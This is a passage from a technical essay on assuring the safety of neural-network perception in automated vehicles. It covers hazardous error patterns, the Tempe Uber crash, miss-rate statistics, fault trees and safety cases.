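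The 2018 paper instead proposes proving that a network is correct in parts of its input space. Its method groups training inputs that have the same correct label and lie close together. A solver then tries to prove that the network assigns this label to every possible input in the region around the group. The paper applies the method to a network that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The method proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels.

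That network had only five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. For a car camera, the paper only sketches an example in which a network recognises a red traffic light and the car must stop within three seconds. Any image outside the proven regions would need a separate safeguard while the car is driving.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima end the backward derivation at the network's output, where the error pattern becomes a requirement with an upper limit on how often it may occur. The derivation therefore needs a clear boundary between the network and the conventional software, where the outputs have a meaning engineers can specify, such as "vehicle at 40 metres".

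### Calculating the safe sequences for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how software can automatically derive the condition on the network for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera supplies images to TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

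The researchers divided the position and angle into a few intervals and modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if perception is perfect. Then they removed the network from the model and allowed any estimate, however wrong, at any time.

An algorithm works backwards from the states in which the aircraft breaks a safety limit and marks every state where the network's next estimate can no longer prevent this. It then groups the states that the aircraft could be in after the same sequence of estimates. If any state in a group is a failure, the algorithm rejects that sequence. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption about the network. Any network that produces only these sequences keeps the modelled aircraft safe, even if nobody knows the aircraft's true position.

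In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of the line, near it or right of it, and it points left, straight ahead or right. It starts near the line, pointing straight ahead. Suppose the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the left. The controller steers right, and the aircraft moves right of the line and points right. It can still recover, but the assumption now permits only estimates that make the controller steer left, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and steering right again would turn it too far.

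The network's output can be incorrect and still be acceptable. The researchers also calculated an assumption that includes the aircraft's true position, and from it they extracted separate rules for each position. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the rules allow the network to report that it is near the line and pointing right, because the controller would steer left in either case. An industrial partner uses these rules to help write requirements for the network.

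For the coarsest version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, the assumption had seven, and the calculation took a laptop less than a tenth of a second. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. Calculation time grew much faster than precision, since roughly doubling the number of intervals from 51 to 101 made the calculation take 28 times as long.

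The stopped-vehicle example would already be larger, with about 176,000 combinations if distance is divided into steps of 0.1 metres and speed into steps of 0.1 metres per second. Each combination would need several versions to record how many misses the tracker has bridged. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can run into this problem and suggest grouping states or building the assumption in stages.

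A monitor on the aircraft can also check the assumption and stop the operation when the network's estimates leave the permitted set. To find out how often this would happen, the researchers measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and used them in a probabilistic model. In the model, the monitored aircraft never broke a safety limit, but the probability that the monitor would intervene approached 1 as the aircraft kept taxiing. This probability rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

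### Safe sequences and hazardous sequences

In principle, a list of all safe sequences contains the same information as a list of all hazardous ones, but engineers have to simplify the two lists in opposite directions. An assumption may omit some safe sequences as long as it includes no dangerous ones, while a hazardous error pattern must cover every dangerous sequence, even if it also includes harmless ones like the sequence with 29 misses that the tracker compensated for.

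The two approaches also differ in how much error they allow from the network. The proof for the taxiing aircraft holds only while the network stays within the assumption, so a single departure voids the guarantee. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that the detector will sometimes produce the hazardous pattern and limit how often it does so. Their approach fits ISO 21448 better because the standard's numerical acceptance criteria are rates of harm rather than absolute guarantees.

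For the stopped vehicle, an assumption about the detector's output alone would be useless, because the output "nothing ahead" is correct on an empty road but dangerous behind a stopped car. A rule based only on the output would treat both cases the same, so to prevent a collision it would also have to stop the car from driving on a clear road. The taxiing problem is easier because the aircraft starts from a known position and the monitor can compute where it might be after each command.

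Counting misses requires ground truth, which testers can add to recorded data but a car on the road doesn't have. If the car's only detector fails to find a vehicle, the car can't register the miss. The pattern can therefore serve as a test requirement, but a car can't use it as a monitor unless another sensor detects the missed vehicle.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, had a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks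 among the contributing factors.

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
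| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated unknown objects as stationary. While the classification stayed the same, the software predicted the path from the object's recent positions and a typical goal for its class, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

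At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around it, and a rule against false alarms suppressed braking for one second. The car then began only a gentle slowdown, because its software was designed not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent the collision. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A count of missed detections would not have captured this sequence of errors, because the system had found an object in the right place. A detector with the same output could meet any limit on misses. The dangerous error was in the prediction, which did not include the likely case that the object would keep moving across the road.

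A suitable pattern for the planner's input would therefore count the steps in which the predicted path does not cross the car's path but the pedestrian's real path does. According to the NTSB, the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 mph (20 m/s), the car needs about 42 metres to stop within these limits, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. For the car to stop before reaching the pedestrian, the planner needed the correct path roughly 2.1 seconds or more before the impact.

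The first detection came 3.5 seconds before that deadline. If time is divided into steps of a tenth of a second, the hazardous pattern is a wrong predicted path in each of the first 35 steps. In Tempe, the software didn't place the object fully in the car's path until 44 steps after the first detection. The limit is somewhat cautious, since a car that only slowed down might have given the pedestrian time to get out of the way.

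Working back through the prediction rules reveals a pattern of hazardous classifier errors. The software predicted that the object would stay still when its classification changed, and could predict a path along the lane when the classification was steady but wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the object's history and still predicted the wrong path, so even a classifier that had reported a bicycle in every frame might not have led it to expect a crossing.

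Away from a crosswalk, the software had to continually classify a pedestrian as a pedestrian to predict that she would cross. The hazardous pattern at the classifier's output is thus any sequence of labels without a long enough unbroken run of "pedestrian" before the deadline. The NTSB doesn't give the software details that determine the required length, but the Tempe sequence fits the pattern for any length, because the label "pedestrian" never appeared.

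Engineers could have found the rule that discarded the history by reading the conventional code, without analysing a neural network, but they would first have had to model a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to model this, because its operators had met such pedestrians during testing and were trained for such encounters, but its software didn't treat crossing there as a possible goal.

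After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. Changes like these alter the weakest precondition even if the classifier stays the same, because changing labels no longer erase the record of the object's movement. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking.

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Because it also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show whether the new prediction rules would have prevented the crash if her label had kept changing as it did originally.

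## How often an AI component produces a hazardous error pattern

Engineers work backwards from the brakes to obtain a limit on the detector's errors, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". They then have to measure how often the detector reaches that limit, because they can't predict a neural network's behavior from its code as they can the tracker's and planner's. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use test data to estimate the probability that this error pattern occurs during one approach to a stopped vehicle. Each trial is a whole approach, because a single frame can't contain a pattern.

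### Estimating the rate class by class

The probability depends heavily on what the sensor sees, so engineers first divide the input-relevant conditions into classes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest dividing them by the type and pose of the stopped vehicle, the road layout and the weather, using existing catalogues of road conditions. Engineers then collect test approaches for each class from recorded drives, and add synthetic data if they have too few. They count how many approaches in each class contain the pattern, and weight the result by how often the car meets that class on the road:

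rate of the pattern = Σ *P*(pattern | class) × rate of the class

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Class | Share of approaches | Approaches with the pattern | Contribution per million approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle, clear weather | 94% | 1 in 10 million | 0.094 |
| Ordinary vehicle, rain or fog | 5% | 1 in 1 million | 0.05 |
| Unusual vehicle | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

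In total, the pattern occurs 1.14 times per million approaches, or once in 8.7 million km if the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 10 km. Unusual vehicles account for 87 per cent of the total, although the car rarely encounters one.

The weights don't depend on the detector, so engineers can take them from other sources. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) suggests weather records and vehicle sales statistics. If 3 per cent of stopped vehicles in another region are unusual, engineers can change the weights and estimate a rate of one pattern in about 3.2 million km without a new test. This assumes that the detector performs as well within each class there as in the first region.

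Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that if the rate is too high, engineers can improve the detector, make the later components less sensitive to its errors, or exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain.

Counting patterns directly takes a great deal of data. By the formula used for test fleets, engineers need about three million approaches without a single pattern to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it occurs in at most one approach in a million. Showing this separately for ten classes takes about thirty million. Estimating how often the detector misses a vehicle in a single frame takes only a few thousand labelled frames, so engineers may try to calculate the probability of the pattern from that rate.

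### Why the average miss rate is not enough

For the driving software WISE-ADS, simulation tests put the hazardous pattern at 24 or more misses in 56 frames. Suppose the detector misses the stopped vehicle in 10 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The average approach then has 5.6 misses, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of at least 24:

*P* = Σ C(56, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(56 − *k*), summed from *k* = 24 to 56

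C(56, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 56. The result is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion.

If one stopped vehicle in a thousand were of a kind the detector never finds, and nothing else changed, the average miss rate would rise from 10 to 10.09 per cent, but the probability of the pattern would rise by a factor of nearly six million, to about 1 in 1,000. If all misses were independent, the detector would have to miss about 23 per cent of frames to produce the pattern that often.

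A test of single frames would probably not reveal the problem. A thousand approaches contain 56,000 frames. Even if these were all independent, the standard error of the measured miss rate would be about 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the 0.09 points that the undetectable vehicles add. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the thousand approaches include no such vehicle.

The pattern can also become common even if there is no vehicle that the detector always misses. If misses come in blocks of eight frames, and the detector misses each of the seven blocks in an approach with a probability of 10 per cent, the pattern occurs in 2.6 per cent of approaches. In the worst case, the detector misses exactly 24 frames in some approaches and none in the others, and an average miss rate of 10 per cent could then produce the pattern in 23 per cent of approaches. The share of approaches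 with the pattern can therefore range from practically zero to nearly one in four for the same average miss rate.

Researchers often rate detectors by mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that averages over all object types. *LFA* (2026) points out that this average can mask individual missed objects. To make each miss visible, it instead marks a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in it. This method still evaluates each frame separately.

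Even a short series of missed detections can be hazardous when the car is following another vehicle closely. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports on highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames at ten frames per second. The car collided with it in 27.3 per cent of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

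### Misses that persist and misses that scatter

Whether engineers can treat errors as independent depends on the cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that is waiting to turn left and repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They consider the errors independent if precipitation interferes with the sensor, but if the cause is how the oncoming car's surface reflects light, the error will recur in every frame. Similarly, they consider independence a reasonable assumption for missed detections of typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

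Raindrops are in different places each time the lidar scans the road, but the stopped car's shape and paint stay the same between frames, so a miss they cause can persist. It may still end as the automated car approaches and the stopped car fills more of the image, but by then it may be too late to brake.

Misses in rain are independent of one another only if the rain is about equally intense across the class. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of frames in light rain and 35 per cent in heavy rain, and each kind of rain accounts for half of the rainy approaches. An engineer who puts all rain into one class will measure an average miss rate of 20 per cent. Assuming independence, the engineer will then calculate that the pattern occurs in 8 out of 100,000 approaches. It actually occurs in nearly 7 per cent of them, about 800 times as often, and almost always in heavy rain.

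Engineers avoid this error by counting patterns in whole approaches, since each recorded approach already contains any dependence between its frames. The classes then don't have to be uniform, as long as the test approaches are representative of those on the road.

Dependence between frames may also help detect errors while the car is driving. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar detectors that tracks statistics of the network's internal activity over several frames. It checks them for signs that the detector is missing an object or is about to, because the planner gets no warning of a miss and a single frame may not reveal it.

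### The 2021 safety case for perception

Salay and colleagues, including Czarnecki and Kuwajima, developed an earlier version of the method for perception alone. They use the term "hazardous misperception pattern" for what Czarnecki and Kuwajima later call a hazardous error pattern, and define "perception-only conditions", such as lighting, which make misses more or less likely but don't change how the car has to drive.

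Their safety case, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects the accuracy of a detector to the crash rate of the car. For each scenario, it multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(crash) = *P*(crash | pattern, scenario) × *P*(pattern | scenario) × *P*(scenario)

The detector mainly affects the second factor. Engineers split this factor by perception-only condition, measure the miss rate per frame in each, and use a "linking expression", such as the binomial formula, to convert that rate into the probability of the pattern. The template allows a different expression for each condition, for example one for rain and another for reflectance.

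The miss rate in this calculation counts only errors that can contribute to the hazard. If the hazard involves a stopped car directly ahead, only failures to detect that car count. A missed cyclist on the pavement would lower an ordinary accuracy score but doesn't change this miss rate.

Salay and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and brakes at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared. The shortest interruption that leads to a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames, and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed detections, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames, so the hazardous pattern is "at least 14 misses in 55 frames". This pattern also includes harmless sequences, such as two separate groups of nine misses, because the tracker keeps the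 car through each group.

As with WISE-ADS, the nine extra misses apply only if the tracker is already tracking the stopped car when the approach begins. If the detector misses the car from the first frame, a crash becomes unavoidable after only 12 misses, based on the paper's figures for speed and braking.

The researchers tested PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on the public KITTI dataset, which was recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe during the day in clear summer weather. They expected the network to miss more objects in crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, so they tested these separately.

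| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the pattern, per approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

Weighting this by how common crowded scenes are gives an upper limit of about 1 pattern in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every pattern ends in a crash, so the upper limit is one crash per 5,000 km. That is far too high for a car on public roads, but the actual rate could be much lower.

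Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of this figure, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. This is because there were only 67 crowded frames, with three misses among them, which left a wide margin of error. The binomial formula magnifies that margin, so raising the miss rate from 4.5 to 11 per cent makes the pattern almost 20,000 times as likely. If the engineers had measured the same 4.5 per cent on 1,479 crowded frames, the limit for crowded scenes would have been about 1 in 380,000. They could improve the result much more cheaply by labelling more crowded frames than by building a better detector.

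The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for unusual cars. If one stopped car in a thousand were of a kind the detector always missed, the pattern would occur in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. The 99 per cent confidence level does not account for this, because it covers only the sampling error in the miss rate.

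In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused this safety case for a camera-based detector. An algorithm learned ten classes of conditions from weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. They treated every miss in a single frame as a crash instead of calculating the probability of the 14-miss pattern. In the eight classes they kept, their upper limit on the miss rate was 23 per cent. Their assumption isn't necessarily conservative, although they describe it that way, because if misses were independent at that rate, about 40 per cent of the longest approaches would contain at least 14 of them.

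### Modelling the network as a table of probabilities

Engineers can also put the measured error rates into a model of the whole system and calculate the probability of failure without first deriving an error pattern. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a table that gives, for each true state of the system, the probability of each estimate the network might produce. The researchers fill in the table by running the network on labelled test data and counting how often it produces each estimate.

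The table, combined with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion, gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Software can then calculate how likely the system is to reach a failure. This method works for networks of any size because the model contains only their measured outputs.

The first case study is the taxiing aircraft whose safe sequences Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated. Its network, TaxiNet, identified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but 54 per cent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each lighting condition. They assumed at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft starts near the centre line and points roughly along it, and calculated how likely it is to break a safety limit during two periods of 20 time steps each.

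| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Using one table for all images would overestimate the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and considerably underestimate it in the dark.

The second case study is a simulated model race car that uses lidar to find its way around a track. The conditions are the track segments: left turns, right turns and straights. The car fails if it leaves the track or takes too long over a segment. From a good starting position, it had at most a 6.9 per cent probability of failing over four right turns and 33.8 per cent over four left turns. It never failed on straights. From these results, developers would know to work on left turns first.

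Engineers often can't know in what order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a requirement on the starting position that limits the probability of failure in any one segment to ε. They also check that a car that completes the segment again meets the requirement, so that the same limit applies to the next segment. After *k* segments in any order,

*P*(failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

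For right turns and straights, Watson and colleagues found such a requirement with ε = 0.13. This gives a limit of 43 per cent for four segments, far above the 6.9 per cent calculated for four right turns from a good start. For the aircraft in any mixture of bright and dark periods, ε is 0.306, and the limit reaches 84 per cent after five periods. They acknowledge that the limit isn't tight, and they advise caution about all these probabilities because the models are coarse.

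A more serious problem for the stopped vehicle is the assumption that the network's estimates depend only on the current state and the lighting or track segment. In such a model, each frame is a new draw from the table. A worn stretch of centre line that misleads the network for ten frames in a row would appear only as a slightly higher error rate everywhere. Similarly, the vehicle that the detector never finds would add 0.09 points to the miss rate for all vehicles. Engineers could give unusual vehicles their own table, but only if they already knew that the detector had trouble with them.

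The tables also contain measured frequencies, which may differ from the true probabilities. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) both replace each frequency with a confidence interval.

Cleaveland and colleagues study a car with emergency braking that approaches a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance into intervals and estimate a range for the detection probability in each. They widen each range because a detector finds the obstacle more often at the near end of an interval than at the far end. They tested this on a simulated detector whose true detection probability they knew. With the widening, the calculated range for the probability of stopping safely always contained the observed value, but without it, this was true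 only when the intervals were very small.

The confidence intervals account for limited data, but not for persistent misses. In this model, detection also depends only on the current state and random noise. The simulation used a weighted random draw to determine detection in each frame, which made misses independent by design, so the experiment couldn't test the independence assumption.

### The dispute over triggering conditions

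Engineers can use any of these methods without knowing why the detector fails, but ISO 21448 also asks them to identify the triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies methods listed in the standard, such as analysing boundary values and system architecture, to a trajectory planner. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) finds that most earlier work on functional insufficiencies also concentrates on their triggering conditions.

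Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that identifying these conditions "may neither be feasible nor necessary to assure safety". A detector may miss a vehicle because of the background, or because of a property of the image that nobody can describe. To prove that one detail caused the miss, engineers may need a second image that differs only in that detail, and they may be unable to produce one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think that methods for explaining neural networks' decisions don't yet help enough in practice. They consider statistical effects easier to establish, for instance by adding artificial fog to test data and measuring how the rate of the error pattern changes. Adee's causal network, which separates the effect of occlusion from that of traffic density, is another example of this approach.

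They argue mainly that engineers can show the car is safe enough without knowing the cause. If the acceptance criterion is a maximum crash rate, engineers only need to measure the pattern's rate in each class and add up the results. A pattern that occurs in one approach in ten million is equally rare whether or not anyone can explain it. They accept that knowing the cause can help engineers correct the problem and strengthen the safety case. They also recommend using lists of known triggering conditions to choose the classes and the test data.

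The best reply is that engineers can't justify a repair or apply the measured rates to new conditions without knowing the cause. Salvi and colleagues also hold that engineers need to know the cause to mitigate the errors effectively. In their own results, two of the ten classes were unreliable. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, which at least suggests a cause. The other consisted of images of city streets on overcast days, with a particular brightness and contrast. Engineers can bar the car from driving in such conditions, but the class gives them little idea of what to change in the detector.

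Salvi and colleagues also used the learned classes to warn of misses in new images from the permitted conditions. The warnings caught none of the misses they counted as hazardous for a stopped car. They attribute this to how few hazards remained after they excluded the worst conditions.

The reply is weaker for repairs than for new conditions. Engineers who don't know the cause can retrain the detector with more images from the problem class and measure the error rate again. If the rate falls far enough on new test data, they have good evidence that the repair worked, even if they found it by trial and error.

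They have no such evidence when conditions change. Suppose a detector never finds empty flatbed trailers, which make up 0.1 per cent of the stopped lorries in the test region. The engineers measure a rate of 1 pattern in 1,000 approaches for the class "lorries", without knowing why. The car then goes on sale in a port city where 2 per cent of stopped lorries are empty flatbeds, and the rate rises to 1 in 50. Lorries may be no more common there than in the test region, so reweighting the classes wouldn't correct the estimate. The engineers would have given flatbeds their own class if they had known the cause, but since they didn't, they need new test data from the port.

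Czarnecki and Kuwajima's argument is therefore sound if the car stays in the conditions the test data represent and engineers count patterns in whole approaches. For very rare patterns, that can take millions of approaches. Engineers can test less by calculating the rate from single frames, but to choose a linking expression they must know whether the misses persist or scatter. That depends on the cause of the misses, so this method requires some of the knowledge that Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider unnecessary.

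## Adding up the risk: fault trees and safety cases

The acceptance criterion limits the risk from the whole car on all the roads it may use, but an estimate of how often the detector produces a hazardous error pattern covers only one component in one kind of scenario. The wheel sensor can also misread the speed, and the planner can fail to account for a pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to combine many estimates. They draw fault trees to work out how the causes act together, and write a safety case to argue that the total risk stays within the limit.

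### Fault trees whose events last for seconds

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and branches into its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the event, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Suppose a car can't brake if its brake controller fails or if both its hydraulic circuits leak. The controller fails on one trip in 100 million, and each circuit leaks on one trip in 100,000. If the leaks are independent, both circuits leak on one trip in 10 billion, and the car loses its brakes on about 1.01 trips in 100 million. Under ISO 26262, engineers use fault trees to calculate the risk from random hardware failures.

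Every event in the tree either happens or doesn't. That suits a leaking pipe, but "the detector misses the vehicle" happens on many approaches and usually does no harm. Some extended fault trees have gates that depend on the order of events, such as a gate that responds only if a pump fails before its backup. Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead make each node in their tree a pattern over time, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames", which either occurs during an approach or doesn't.

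Their tree for the stopped vehicle has four nodes. The top event is a braking interruption of at least 19 steps out of 150. This happens because the tracker has no track in at least 19 steps, which in turn is caused by the exact set of detector errors that the tracker can't bridge. The single-line arrows between these three nodes represent causes. In this tree, each node occurs if and only if its cause does, after a short delay.

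The fourth node is the simpler pattern, "at least 19 misses". A double-line arrow leads to it from the exact set and stands for logical implication, because the simpler pattern is an over-approximation of the exact set. Therefore

*P*(interruption pattern) = *P*(exact set) ≤ *P*(at least 19 misses)

and engineers can limit the top event by limiting the one node that is easy to count. They can't read the double arrow as a cause, though. An approach with 29 scattered misses that the tracker bridges belongs to the fourth node and leads to nothing. Larger trees can contain several double arrows, because engineers may simplify one component's pattern and then work backwards from the simplified version.

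### Missed detections and a wrong speed

The tree for the stopped vehicle is a single chain because only one input to the planner is ever wrong. In a real car, the tracker may lose the vehicle while the wheel sensor underestimates the speed, which makes the planner brake too weakly.

If speed errors of up to about 5 per cent count as normal, the limit on interruptions is 16 steps instead of 19. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then divide the top event, hazardous braking, into three branches:

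- The tracker loses the vehicle for at least 16 steps, and the speed error is normal.
- The tracker loses it for fewer than 16 steps, and the car underestimates its speed by more than 5 per cent.
- The tracker loses it for at least 16 steps, and the car also underestimates its speed by more than 5 per cent.

No approach can fall into two branches, so engineers can add the branches' probabilities. They need the lower limit of 16 because, if they kept 19, an approach with 18 lost steps and a speed reading 5 per cent too low would not belong to any branch, even though it could end in contact.

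Call the hazardous tracking pattern *M* and the excessive speed error *S*. If they are independent,

*P*(hazardous braking) = *P*(*M*) × (1 − *P*(*S*)) + (1 − *P*(*M*)) × *P*(*S*) + *P*(*M*) × *P*(*S*)

which comes to *P*(*M*) + *P*(*S*) − *P*(*M*) × *P*(*S*). Suppose *M* occurs in one approach in a million and *S* in two. The last term is then 2 in a trillion, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima drop it. The risk is the sum of the two probabilities, 3 in a million.

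They justify the formula by the independence of the two errors in their system, but even without independence the sum doesn't underestimate the risk, because the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. If wet snow covers the lidar and also makes the wheels slip, so that the wheel sensor reads too low, *M* and *S* will often coincide. In the extreme case, *M* never occurs without *S*, and the total falls to 2 in a million.

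Dependence does matter if the acceptance criterion sets a stricter limit for severe crashes. A car that brakes both late and too weakly tends to hit harder, so the third branch may account for most of the severe crashes. If the failures are independent, the estimate for that branch is 2 in a trillion, but with the snow it could be as high as 1 in a million.

### Fog in front of two sensors

A shared cause of failure distorts the calculation far more when sensors are redundant. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar and brakes if either detects the vehicle. It fails to brake only if both miss the vehicle, so engineers multiply the two probabilities instead of adding them. If each sensor produces the hazardous pattern in one approach in 1,000 and the two fail independently, the car fails in one approach in a million.

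Now let 1 per cent of approaches take place in thick fog, where each sensor produces the pattern in 5 per cent of approaches. To keep the average at one in 1,000, each must produce it in about one in 2,000 approaches outside fog. Even if the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, both now fail in

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.000505² ≈ 25 in a million

approaches. That is 25 times the first estimate, although neither sensor has become worse on average, and 99 per cent of these failures happen in fog. If the same patches of fog always defeat both sensors, the figure rises to about 500 in a million.

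Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that a design that relies on redundancy needs an explicit model of simultaneous failures. They suggest defining a single hazardous error pattern that covers both sensors, for example "at least 19 frames in which camera and lidar both miss the vehicle". Engineers can count this pattern in recordings made with both sensors, and the count includes the effect of any dependence between the sensors' failures. But they need as many recorded approaches to a vehicle as for any other rare pattern, so they lose the reduction in test data that makes redundancy attractive.

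That saving can be large. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of its simplified examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Each sensor's miss probability is estimated as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two, so that even a sensor with no recorded misses gets an estimate above zero. If the sensors are independent, the probability that at least two miss is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the system only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

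However, the thousand test encounters can't confirm that the sensors fail independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something that defeats two of the sensors at once, that alone makes the car fail about nine times as often as calculated. There is a 90 per cent chance that the test includes no such pedestrian.

Werling and colleagues give several examples of this problem. Radar and lidar both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped vehicle. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with long braking distances. To limit such effects, their framework uses sensors that work on different principles, trains the sensors' networks on separate data, and estimates each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario. It also retains influences that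 look too weak to matter for one sensor if they affect several.

Engineers model the remaining dependence with a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram Adee used for missed detections. Rain becomes a node with arrows to every sensor it affects, and engineers estimate each sensor's errors separately for each amount of rain. This extends the fog calculation to more causes. If two quantities vary together for unknown reasons, engineers can use a copula, a function that describes how quantities depend on each other separately from how each one varies. Werling and colleagues demonstrate a Gaussian copula. Its drawback for rare failures is that it treats the most extreme values as almost independent unless the correlation is perfect.

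An older method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each sensor's failures affects all sensors at once. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 approaches and the share is 5 per cent, two sensors fail together at least once in 20,000 approaches, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. The result depends almost entirely on that share, and Werling and colleagues point out that such parameters are hard to estimate because the failures are so rare.

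### The safety case from the top claim down

A fault tree covers one unwanted event in one scenario. A safety argument for the whole car needs a wider structure, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima provide a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The template extends the 2021 perception safety case by Salay and colleagues to other components and adds the vehicle and system levels.

| Level | Claim | Main evidence |
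|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car causes crashes no more often than the accepted rate | The limits for all scenarios, plus a remainder, add up to no more than that rate |
| Scenario | Crashes into stopped vehicles stay within their share | Field data on how often the car approaches one |
| Hazardous behaviour | No such crash happens without the hazardous behaviour pattern | The Clause 6 model |
| Component | The detector causes no more than its share of the pattern | Weakest preconditions, checked in simulation |
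| Condition class | The detector stays within its limit in fog, for example | Tests of the detector |

The upper levels are meant to be purely deductive, so each claim there follows if the claims below it are true. Only the lowest claims rest on generalising from test results. The sum at the top works because the template defines scenarios that don't overlap. For example, a stopped vehicle at a junction is either a scenario of its own or counted under only one of the two categories, stopped vehicles or junctions.

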